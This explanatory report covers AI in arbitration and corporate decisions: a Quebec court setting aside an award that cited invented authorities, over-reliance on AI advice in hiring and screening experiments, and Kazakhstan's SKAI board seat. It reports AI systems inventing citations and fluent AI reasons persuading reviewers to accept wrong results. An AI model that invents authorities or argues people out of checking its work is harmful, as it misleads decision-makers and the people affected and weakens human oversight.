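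This inference is open to question, because the arbitrator might have decided the case himself and then carelessly relied on an AI for citations. The court's other reason for annulling the award doesn't depend on how he used the AI. The false authorities were central to his reasoning, so the parties could reasonably believe that he would have reconsidered if he had looked them up.

It is less clear whether he would have changed his mind. The court thought the false authorities had probably affected the outcome significantly. But an arbitrator who searched properly might have found the Court of Appeal's decision on the 120-day notice and reached the same conclusion. Osman could therefore be granted a new arbitration and lose again for the same reason.

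### Where assistance ends

The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI. It accepted that decision-makers may use research assistants, clerks and translators, get help with citations, draw on notes prepared by the parties' lawyers, and consult colleagues. It also noted that lawyers increasingly use LLMs to summarise documents, transcribe recordings and improve wording. But the arbitrator must remain responsible for the drafting and keep control of the reasons.

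An arbitrator who asks an AI to put the invoices in date order is clearly getting assistance, while one who asks it who should win and signs the answer has clearly delegated the decision. A harder case is an arbitrator who decides that the notice was late, has an AI write ten pages explaining why, and then checks every citation. The court's concern about false authorities would no longer apply, but its point about discovering mistakes while writing still would, because the arbitrator never had to build the argument.

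The judgment doesn't settle which of these concerns matters more. Under it, an award can stand even if the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool or cited something wrongly, for example if the use was minimal or concerned a minor issue. A court must consider how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award.

Other courts may follow this approach. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. The court relied on a ground that closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards abroad, and one in the United Nations' model arbitration law. A Quebec judgment does not bind courts elsewhere, but many of them apply similar wording.

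Santé Québec pointed to two failed Canadian challenges. Applicants who had been refused immigration complained that officers had used a program called Chinook, and the Federal Court dismissed both cases because the evidence showed that the officers had made the decisions. The Quebec court found these cases of little help. Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that displays an applicant's information, and the immigration department says it contains no AI for decision-making. Neither case concerned an arbitration award, but they suggest that software causes less legal trouble when there is evidence that a person made the decision.

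### Delegation that leaves no trace

The arbitrator in Quebec was caught because the citations were false. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would recognise excessive reliance on AI without such obvious mistakes. If the AI had cited the real decision on the 120-day notice, the award would have looked like ordinary legal work and probably nobody would have noticed. The court also could not have annulled it for weak reasoning alone.

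So the ruling mainly deters careless delegation. An arbitrator can still hand over a case and then spend twenty minutes checking the citations. As AI systems get better at citing real cases or checking their own references, false citations will become rarer even if arbitrators delegate more. An award without false citations could still contain an argument that nobody has thought through.

Other evidence is hard to get. The arbitrator's chat history or early drafts might show what happened, but the duty to keep deliberations secret, which the court used as an argument against delegation, could also prevent the parties from seeing them.

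The AAA's process has a similar gap. Users agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any legal proceedings about the case. They can ask for copies of the case documents, but the AAA decides which of these are privileged or confidential. Arbitrators need some protection from losing parties who want to question them about every decision. But if the arbitrator approved the draft against the roofer after two minutes, the roofer would struggle to prove it.

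It would help a little if arbitrators stated in every award which AI tools they used and for what. A dishonest arbitrator could still lie, but many people who would quietly use a chatbot might hesitate to sign a false statement about it. The AAA could also record when the arbitrator opened the draft, how long it stayed open and what they changed, then release that record if a court asked. Time spent with a document open is weak evidence of careful reading, though an unusually short time would suggest that the arbitrator hadn't read the draft carefully.

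### What consent changes

A common guideline for arbitrators would rule out much of what the AAA's system does if the parties had not agreed to it. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, as quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, advises arbitrators not to delegate legal analysis, or the application of the law to the facts, to an AI if this could influence the decision. The AAA's system does both before the arbitrator finalises the award.

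| | AAA's AI Arbitrator | The Quebec award |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to use AI | Both parties, before they submit their evidence | None |
| Who chose the arbitrator | The AI, from the AAA's roster | The parties, from a list of ten |
| What the parties could check beforehand | The AI's summaries | Nothing |
| The human's agreed task | Review, revise and sign the AI's draft | Decide the case and give reasons |

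*Arbitration Matters* argues that parties are free to hand over some or all of the decision to an AI, perhaps because it is cheaper. Since they chose to use the AI, they would then have very little room to challenge the award on the grounds that an AI was involved.

But the roofer and the builder also agreed to rules under which a human will review the AI draft. By the Quebec court's reasoning, an arbitrator who signed without reading would have broken the agreed procedure, even if the draft was good, though this remains hard to prove. Bates and Torres-Fowler similarly expect challenges to focus on disclosure, fair process and whether the human exercised independent judgement.

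Consent also means less when people don't know what they are accepting. The roofer can learn from the rules that the AI makes a preliminary decision, but not how often arbitrators change it. A roofer who knew that they almost never did, and that the result was therefore closer to an AI's decision than a human's, might still choose the service, since $2,500 is a reasonable price for settling a $40,000 dispute quickly.

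### Invented authorities

The Quebec judgment warns that invented citations are hard to spot because they look exactly like real ones. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also lists them among the known risks of unguided AI. According to its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the AAA restricts its models to defined collections of text and uses retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes. This should reduce invention, but the model can still misstate a real passage or cite it for a claim it doesn't support.

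The documents-only format allows another check. Under the AAA's rules, the AI and the arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. If the draft cites a case that neither side cited, the arbitrator could therefore treat it as suspect until they have looked it up. Software could highlight such cases. This check would have flagged all five false authorities in Quebec, since they appeared only in the arbitrator's own reasoning.

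Checking that a real authority supports the claim takes more work than checking that it exists. The tribunal decision about the 30-day limit existed under another name, and someone who confirmed only that there was a case about a 30-day limit might have accepted the citation. They would have had to read far enough to see that the limit came from a statute. An arbitrator with three paid hours has to choose which citations to check this closely, and should start with those that would change the result if they were wrong.

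### What an internal panel can borrow

A company could use several of these safeguards when an AI helps with staff grievances or budget disputes. Suppose an employee says their manager wrongly refused to pay them for 60 hours of overtime. The employee and the manager should each check the AI's summary of their own case before it drafts anything. The panel should give the AI a fixed set of documents, such as the contract, the timesheets and the overtime policy. A named person should then look up every policy clause and past decision the draft cites, because an AI can invent a clause in a staff handbook as easily as a court case.

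The panel could also go further than the AAA by showing the draft to both sides and giving them a few days to point out mistakes. It could also have the reviewer write down a provisional answer, with a sentence or two of reasons, before opening the draft. Doing so takes perhaps ten minutes in a small case and makes it harder for the reviewer to adopt the AI's answer without noticing. If the company keeps the provisional answer, the draft and the final decision, it can later count how often they differed.

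Voluntary participation is harder for a company to copy. The builder can refuse the AI and still use the AAA's ordinary procedure, but an employee may worry that refusing will look uncooperative. The company should offer a human-only process that is no slower or less favourable, and should not tell the manager named in the complaint which process the employee chose. It can also ask reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, and replace a reviewer if somebody objects.

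Other protections depend on arbitration law, so a company can't create them with a policy. Under the AAA's rules, the winner can ask a court to enter judgment on the award, and a court can set the award aside if the arbitrator seriously departed from the agreed procedure. An internal ruling normally has neither protection, so the employee would have to rely on an internal appeal or whatever employment law allows.

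The law can also restrict who may arbitrate. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that France's code of civil procedure requires a human arbitrator, and that awards drafted by AI may be challenged when a party tries to enforce them abroad. A company that wants a binding decision on a serious dispute therefore needs a proper arbitration agreement and legal advice on where it will have to enforce the award. For the 60 hours of overtime, the company would probably do better to treat the AI's draft as advice. The AAA's rules allow something similar, since the parties can agree at the start that the award will not bind them.

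## When people defer to the AI, and what reduces it

A person signs every award that the American Arbitration Association's AI drafts, and many companies have somebody approve an AI's shortlist or forecast. Human review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. In experiments, people often defer too much and sometimes too little, and their opinion of the AI poorly predicts which they will do.

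### Measuring reliance

Suppose the head of personnel expects 40 people to resign over the office move. An AI predicts 80, and the head changes the estimate to 70. Researchers measure this shift as the weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it completely. If a manager expects 40 resignations, and revises this to 70 after the AI predicts 80, the weight is 0.75. The measure doesn't show whether the manager was right to move. The revision cuts the manager's error from 35 to 5 if 75 people resign, but raises it from 5 to 25 if only 45 do.

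For yes-or-no decisions, researchers measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right ones that they reject. Suppose a recruiter checks 100 AI recommendations to invite or reject an applicant, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The recruiter accepts 12 of the wrong ones and 72 of the right ones. Over-reliance is then 12 out of 20, or 60%, and under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The recruiter makes 80 correct decisions, as many as the AI would have made alone. A manager who knew only that the recruiter agreed with the AI 84% of the time couldn't work out any of these figures.

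Some errors that look like over-reliance on an AI would happen without it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on tutoring decisions and counted it as over-reliance whenever both the AI and the person were wrong. When the AI gave only a label, tutors were also wrong on 66% of the questions it got wrong, and people without a tutoring background on 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions got some of these questions wrong too, though significantly less often. Only the difference between the error rates with and without AI suggestions measures the AI's influence.

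### When a reviewer adds mistakes

Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 applications into "invite" and "reject", and a recruiter reviews every result. The AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The recruiter catches a share *c* of those errors but also overturns a share *w* of the correct results. The share of wrong results after the review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If the AI errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and the recruiter catches 30% of the errors, 70 remain. A recruiter who also overturns 2% of the 900 correct results adds 18 errors, for a total of 88, or 8.8%. Overturning 4% adds 36, for a total of 106, or 10.6%, which is worse than the 10% error rate without review.

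The review breaks even when w, the share of correct AI results that the recruiter wrongly overturns, equals ec / (1 − e), where e is the AI's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the recruiter corrects. With e at 10% and c at 30%, the break-even point is 3.3%. If the AI improves and errs in only 2% of cases, it falls to about 0.6%, so the recruiter can wrongly overturn at most 6 of 980 correct results before the review does more harm than good. A useful reviewer can therefore become harmful as the AI improves, even if the reviewer's own performance stays the same.

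Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to check its work becomes more expensive. Suppose a recruiter values the effort of checking one file properly at £5, and a proper check always reveals any error. A bonus for each error found would have to be at least £50 to make checking worthwhile if one file in ten is wrong, and at least £500 if one in a hundred is.

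The formula gives all errors equal weight. If rejecting a good applicant harms the company much more than interviewing a weak one, a recruiter who mainly prevents good applicants from being rejected may be worth having even if total errors rise.

A company should also find out how well its people decide without the AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a common pattern in which the AI is more accurate than the person, who makes its results worse by intervening in the wrong cases. But the AI isn't always more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessments for only some defendants. The assessments did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm or an LLM would have made them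 less accurate.

### What written reasons did at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of screening for the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, one of MIT Solve's yearly competitions to fund projects with a social purpose. Its 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 proposals were good enough for the next round. They worked without AI, with a bare recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are more useful as evidence about people than about current models.

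Without AI, screeners made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. This is only slightly more than the 47% or so expected by chance, given that GPT-4 passed 42% of the proposals and unaided screeners passed 68%. Showing screeners GPT-4's recommendation without reasons raised agreement to 73%, and adding reasons raised it only to 75%.

Most of the deference therefore came from seeing a recommendation at all. The reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of judgement.

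| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners who passed the proposal without AI | Change with a bare recommendation | Change with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | +10 points | +10 points |
| Reject on factual criteria | 41% | −23 points | −20 points |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 76% | −20 points | −32 points |

A likely explanation is that screeners could check a factual claim against the proposal but had nothing comparable to check when GPT-4 called an idea weak, so a fluent paragraph may have seemed like evidence. GPT-4 and the unaided screeners also disagreed most on these judgements of quality, so GPT-4's reasons persuaded people most where they had the most cause to doubt them.

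Expertise did little to reduce deference. The AI's overall effect did not differ significantly between experts and other screeners. In an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux said that experts examined the suggestions more critically but usually agreed with them in the end, and that the AI did not speed up evaluation.

Versions of the study differ on whether this deference did harm, but none found that giving reasons improved decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that screening was better with AI recommendations than without AI, and that adding reasons did not improve it further. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the newest version finds an improvement only from recommendations without reasons.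 When given reasons, screeners rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, because they were less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong.

### Copying a biased shortlist

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans screened CVs for jobs such as construction manager and housekeeper. Each time, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers had checked beforehand that the four qualified CVs were about equally good. They also wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves, which let them control the bias exactly.

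For well-paid jobs, people who saw no recommendations chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. When the AI recommended only the white candidates, this rose to 90%, and when it recommended only the non-white ones, it fell to 9%. The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on their measurements of real language models. With this bias, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and people did so 75% of the time.

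With the strongest bias, the AI recommended two candidates of the same race, so a participant who accepted both and added one more favoured that race whoever the third candidate was. Because the candidates were equally good, an auditor would see nothing wrong with any single shortlist and would find the discrimination only by totalling the choices across shortlists. The candidates' equal quality also limits the result, since people might have resisted more if the AI had passed over a clearly better candidate.

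In an exploratory analysis, even people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor shifted their choices toward them by about 45 percentage points when it recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. Recruiters who tell their company they don't trust the AI could therefore still be following its recommendations.

### Forecasting with ChatGPT or with colleagues

Senior people can defer to AI too. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a *Harvard Business Review* experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price after seeing a chart of it. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts were less accurate.

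The result on accuracy is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone was forecasting Nvidia's share price. If it had risen sharply, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters. The effect on confidence doesn't depend on the share price in the same way, so it is the more useful finding. Comparing ChatGPT with peers also can't show how much of the difference came from ChatGPT encouraging people and how much from peers making them more cautious.

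A finance team could test for deference to the AI using its own forecasts. It would need many forecasts of different things, and should record each person's estimate before they consult the AI or anyone else. Otherwise it couldn't calculate the weight of advice or tell whether the AI had moved people in one direction.

### Good advice that people ignore

Some people follow the AI too little. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. It also reviews research in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. Ratings of trust or liking, such as those in the charity experiment, therefore can't replace measurements of what people do.

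A reminder to be sceptical could make the overconfident group less accurate. Suppose a warning raises the share of AI errors that a recruiter catches from 30% to 40%, but also the share of correct results they overturn from 2% to 4%. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, the share of wrong results after review rises from 8.8% to 9.6%. The recruiter would feel more careful and could point to more caught errors, but applicants as a group would be slightly worse off.

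### Do groups check each other?

A committee might seem safer than one recruiter, because any member can notice a mistake. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups at predicting whether defendants would reoffend within two years, the same kind of task the team used a year later to test an AI devil's advocate. The 326 participants saw predictions from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program much older than LLMs. Those in groups discussed each case in a chat until they agreed.

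Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall. The chats suggest two reasons. Members used the prediction as a starting point for their own views, and they sometimes let it break the tie when they disagreed. Letting the AI break ties is convenient for a committee that wants to finish, but it gives the AI a casting vote without the committee having decided that it should have one.

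Groups were, however, more confident when they correctly overruled COMPAS, and their accuracy was more equal across defendants of different races. Groups whose members had more varied ways of thinking relied on COMPAS less but did not make more accurate decisions, so less reliance is not an improvement in itself.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that groups relied on the AI less than individuals did. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, of whom 22 worked alone with an AI and 24 worked in teams of four. The researchers scripted the AI to give 13 right answers and 6 wrong ones, with the first nine all right to build trust. The AI improved both individuals' and teams' results, but discussion with other people helped more.

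Six teams are too few to overturn the earlier result, but the difference between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. A student who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can show that a defendant will not reoffend, so a group that disagrees about a defendant has more reason to accept an outside opinion. The students also wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's, while participants in the COMPAS experiment saw the prediction along with the defendant's details. Most hiring and budget decisions are closer to the reoffending task.

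People can feel more pressure to agree with several AIs than with one. In the three tasks in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the predictions of a panel of AIs and answered again. With five AIs, participants in all three tasks switched to the panel's answer most often when it was unanimous. When the panel was split, they were less willing to follow the majority, but not necessarily more accurate. Since different models often make the same mistakes, unanimity deserves less weight than people seem to give it.

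There is less research on how committees respond to AI advice than on how individual reviewers do. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on people working with AI, found that 19 of the 25 records it classified as being about AI advice described their subject in terms of individuals. Seven of the eight records on AI facilitation used the language of teams. A company that wants to know how its investment committee will react to an AI adviser is therefore often relying on research about people working alone.

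One way to keep a group from deferring to an AI is to use one that has no answer to give. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the AI facilitator helped more groups choose the best candidate even though it didn't have the correct answer. A committee that wants an AI's opinion on the candidates will need other safeguards.

### Writing down an answer first

The simplest safeguard is for people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a tendency they call cognitive surrender. Nave explains to Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a person who surrenders lets the AI make the decision and then takes it for their own, unlike someone using a calculator, who hands over one task and stays in charge. People can't correct for deferring unless they know they have done it, and a written first answer would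 show them.

Recording people's first answers does not stop them from deferring to the AI. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* gave a first answer and still switched when the AIs agreed with each other. The main benefit of the record may be that the company can measure whether the AI helps. If a recruiter's first answers are right in 85% of cases and the final answers in 80%, the AI is making the decisions worse, and the company could not have learned this from the final answers alone.

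A committee should collect each member's first answer privately. If the head of department reads out a score before the analyst has written one, the analyst's answer won't be independent, even if nobody has seen the AI's output yet.

Writing a first answer takes time. Natali and colleagues gave people one minute for this on each puzzle, and at that rate 1,000 applications would take almost 17 hours. Most applications take longer than a minute to read, so the real total would be higher. Answering first may also make people stubborn, particularly those who already overrate themselves. The company should therefore check whether under-reliance rises after it introduces the rule, and could limit the rule to close or expensive decisions.

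### Explanations and confidence scores

At MIT Solve, explanations made people more compliant with the AI, although companies often expect them to help people spot its mistakes. Digital Health Insights similarly reports that explanations sometimes did more harm than good in a *Nature Medicine* study where family doctors and members of the public judged pictures of skin lesions with AI help.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests how this might happen. People who planned nurses' shifts with an AI welcomed its explanations, and four linked the explanations to being more willing to act on its advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They seem to have read the AI's reasons instead of checking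 whether the plan worked.

The explanation could instead point people to the evidence. If the AI judges that an applicant lacks management experience, it could highlight the two lines of the CV it relied on and state what it looked for but did not find, rather than write a paragraph explaining why. The recruiter could then check the AI's judgement against the CV. Showing people arguments for both sides may also help, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims.

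Research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that letting people question an AI can help them rely on it more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but can also lead them to follow it when it is wrong. A recruiter may give up a correct objection if the AI answers every objection fluently.

Displaying the AI's confidence tends to help when the AI is better at the task than the people it advises, but it can make their joint decisions worse when the AI is weaker than they are. The displayed confidence also has to be accurate. If the AI is right in only 70% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, displaying that figure will make over-reliance worse.

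A company can also use the AI's confidence to decide which cases people review. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool, developed with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, that estimated each application's chance of passing and sorted the applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". A member of staff decided the "To Review" applications.

The review formula shows why this can work. Suppose the AI marks the 200 applications it is least sure of, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The recruiter who catches 30% of errors and overturns 4% of correct results reviews only those 200. They fix 18 errors and add about 6, leaving 88, compared with 106 when they reviewed everything. They would also have five times as long for each application. If the AI's selection were no better than random, the 200 applications would contain only 20 errors, and about 101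 errors would remain after the review.

The danger is that nobody checks the errors the AI makes with confidence. The company should have people review a random sample of the "Pass" and "Fail" groups as well. In hiring, it should also count results by race and sex in all three groups, because a biased AI could be equally confident about every candidate it wrongly rejects.

### Pauses, questions and training

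Another approach is to slow people down deliberately, as the researchers Meyer and Melumad recommend in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*. For example, a company could require employees to explain their reasoning before they accept the AI's recommendation, or build tools that ask follow-up questions. The piece offers this as advice and does not test whether such measures catch errors. An employee in a hurry could also ask the AI to write the explanation.

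In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate that challenged people's conclusions, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Questions may work better if they ask for something specific from the file. For example, "Which line of the CV supports this rejection?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Are you sure?"

A two-minute question on each of 1,000 applications adds more than 33 hours of work, and people will probably start clicking through the questions long before the end. A pause is also useful only if people have something to check during it, because looking at the same recommendation for 30 seconds won't reveal that the AI misread a date.

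Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. It takes about five minutes, and companies use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Taking it first changed how people treated candidates for high- and low-status jobs, and raised the selection of some candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seemed to shift people's choices generally, with no clear sign that it made them less likely to copy the AI. A company worried about a biased tool should fix or replace it before training its recruiters.

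### A second reviewer

A colleague's opinion can reduce over-reliance on an AI, but may also lead people to reject the AI's good advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2023), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that letting people choose when to ask a peer could reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, at least in some cases. Asking only when in doubt also takes less of the colleague's time than having them review every decision. But it won't help someone who accepts the AI's mistake without doubting it.

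If a company has every case reviewed more than once, its rule for combining the reviews matters a great deal. The table is for the same AI, which errs in 10% of cases, and reviewers who each catch 30% of its errors, assuming they miss errors independently.

| Arrangement | Wrong results if each reviewer overturns 2% of correct ones | If each overturns 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10.0% | 10.0% |
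| One reviewer | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn the AI | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn it | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 7.9% | 8.3% |

Letting either of two reviewers overturn the AI's decision helps if they rarely make mistakes, but does considerable harm if they make slightly more mistakes. Requiring both to agree before overturning it is safe but catches only 9% of the AI's errors. Using three reviewers works best but takes three times as much work as using one.

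Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. If all three read the same persuasive paragraph from the AI about why an idea is weak, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second and third reviewers will add little. The company can reduce this by hiding the AI's reasons and the other reviewers' decisions until everyone has answered, but people who went through the same training will still miss some of the same errors.

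Rotating who may overrule the AI doesn't catch more errors by itself. If one recruiter wrongly overturns 2% of correct results and another 4%, taking turns gives an average error of 9.7%, while always using the first gives 8.8%. But rotation does keep more people in practice and stop one senior person from becoming the only one who dares to disagree. Naming a committee's tie-breaker before discussion starts would also prevent members from letting the AI break ties, as some groups with COMPAS did.

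### Planted errors

A company can estimate *c*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by adding cases with a known mistake. If a recruiter catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *c* is 30%, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%. The company also needs several hundred cases that it knows are correct to tell whether the recruiter overturns 2% or 4% of them, because whether the review is worth having depends on that difference.

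The unqualified candidate in Wilson and colleagues' experiment served as a planted error of this kind. The CV had been written for another job and the AI never recommended it, yet participants shortlisted this person in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%. The researchers removed those trials from the analysis, so the people who followed the biased AI up to 90% of the time had passed the attention check. A reviewer who catches an obvious mistake may still miss a subtle or repeated one, so the planted errors should resemble the ones the company fears.

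Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. If the AI errs once in 100 files and the company plants four more errors, the recruiter has five to find, and any bonus for finding them can be smaller. But the planted errors could teach the recruiter to expect more errors than there are and to overturn more correct results. The company should measure both effects before adopting the practice permanently.

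Staff may see planted errors as a trap. They are more likely to accept them if the company tells them about the practice in advance and responds to poor results with help before discipline. The company also has to remove every planted case before it affects a real applicant, which is easy to forget when the AI's output goes straight into another system.

### Keeping the skill to check

All these safeguards depend on people who can recognise a bad decision, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. Suppose the recruiter who overturns 2% of correct results gradually goes from catching 30% of errors to catching 15%. The share of wrong results after the review rises from 8.8% to 10.3%, so the company is again paying for a review that adds more errors than it removes. Nobody would see the decline in the day's work, because the recruiter would still be approving and rejecting files as before.

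The experiments on deference lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show how fast people lose the skill of judging without the AI, or whether this happens in every job. A recruiter with 20 years of experience may lose little of that skill in a year, but a new recruiter who has always seen the AI's answer first may never learn to judge an application without it.

A company could have each recruiter decide one application in ten without the AI, then compare the decision with the AI's. At five minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours per 1,000 applications. Recruiters get practice, and the company learns how accurate they are on their own. If a recruiter's unaided accuracy falls over the year, the company can give them training or more unaided work, or stop counting their approval as a check on the AI.

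## Who answers for the decision

Even a company with well-trained reviewers can make a decision that harms someone, and that person will want to know who is responsible. An AI can't pay compensation, lose its job or give evidence in court, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has tested this further than most by giving an AI system a seat on its board.

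### SKAI's seat on the board

Samruk-Kazyna owns stakes in some of Kazakhstan's largest companies, in sectors such as oil, mining and railways. The government is its only shareholder and elects its board, which the prime minister chairs. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) in October 2025 as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI is built on a Kazakh-language model and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It could vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

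Later documents describe SKAI's seat more modestly. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of the national railway company's 2026 draft listing document, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its 2025 sustainability report, lists eight members including SKAI, but the four independent directors are all people. SKAI therefore remains on the board but is apparently no longer classed as independent.

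The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's notices also seem to count SKAI as a board member. *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) reported six members after a removal on 25 September, the day before SKAI's election. One person joined in December, and *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) then reported eight members, which adds up only if SKAI is one of them. The total fell to seven when that person left (*Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed*, 2026) and returned to eight when another person joined (*Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, 2026).

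It is much harder to find out whether SKAI has voted. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, from the 2025 annual report, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election, but not how individual members voted. The Kazakh government's account of the first of these meetings, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, doesn't mention a vote by SKAI either. According to this account, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75%, to 721 billion tenge. The account also gives 7,227 contracts, up from 414 a year earlier, with roughly the same number of producers. One of the contract figures may be a misprint, but a director should have asked about the difference.

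Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies requires the minutes of in-person meetings to show how each member voted on each question. The company keeps the minutes, so it may have a record of SKAI's votes that the public can't see.

One vote could matter on a board of this size. If seven people split four to three in favour of a proposal and SKAI votes against it, the result is a tie. The proposal then fails unless the fund's charter gives the chair a casting vote. SKAI's attendance could also determine whether a meeting is valid. The law requires at least half of the members to attend, so three people and SKAI would be enough on a board of eight. If a court decided that SKAI was never a member, only three of seven would have attended, which is too few.

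### Who would be liable for SKAI's vote

SKAI can't be liable itself, because it is not a legal person. It might not be a valid director either. Kazakhstan's company law allows only individuals to be directors and forbids them to transfer their functions to anyone else, according to an April 2025 version of the English translation on Adilet, the country's legal database.

Ospanov (2025) reports in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that when an association of minority shareholders raised this objection, the fund cited a separate law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the firm Unicase, replies that this law establishes who elects the directors, not who is eligible. That seems the better reading, since the separate law has no eligibility rules to replace the general one.

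In 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, members sent in ballots instead of meeting in person. Somebody has to give SKAI the papers, configure it and perhaps sign its ballot. Ospanov warns that a court could treat this as delegation, which the law forbids.

Suppose the board approves a purchase that loses money, with four people and SKAI in favour and three people against. Under the company law, the three who voted against are exempt from liability. The four who voted in favour could be liable, unless they acted properly and on up-to-date information, and reasonably believed that the purchase would benefit the fund. They might argue that SKAI's analysis was part of that information, and a court would have to decide how carefully they should have checked it. SKAI could not pay for any of the loss, although its vote would have helped to cause it.

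The government, as shareholder, could also challenge the decision, but it chose SKAI, so a challenge seems more likely to come from an outvoted director. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to ask for written assurance that they will be compensated if a court invalidates a decision because SKAI took part.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page still listed SKAI in August 2026. The board may yet change for other reasons. President Tokayev has ordered a review of the management's work by 31 March 2027, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*.

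Directors in Britain and the United States could not pass responsibility to an AI. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. English courts let them delegate work but expect them to supervise it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person. The state protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, staff or advisers they chose with reasonable care. The rule on advisers refers to a person's competence, so directors who rely on an AI would be safer if a named officer or expert had checked its output and presented it as their own advice.

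### An AI director without a vote

A company can avoid most of these legal problems by giving the AI a seat but no vote. Ospanov mentions that International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer. *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, describes a more unusual design, in which the AI could only challenge the board.

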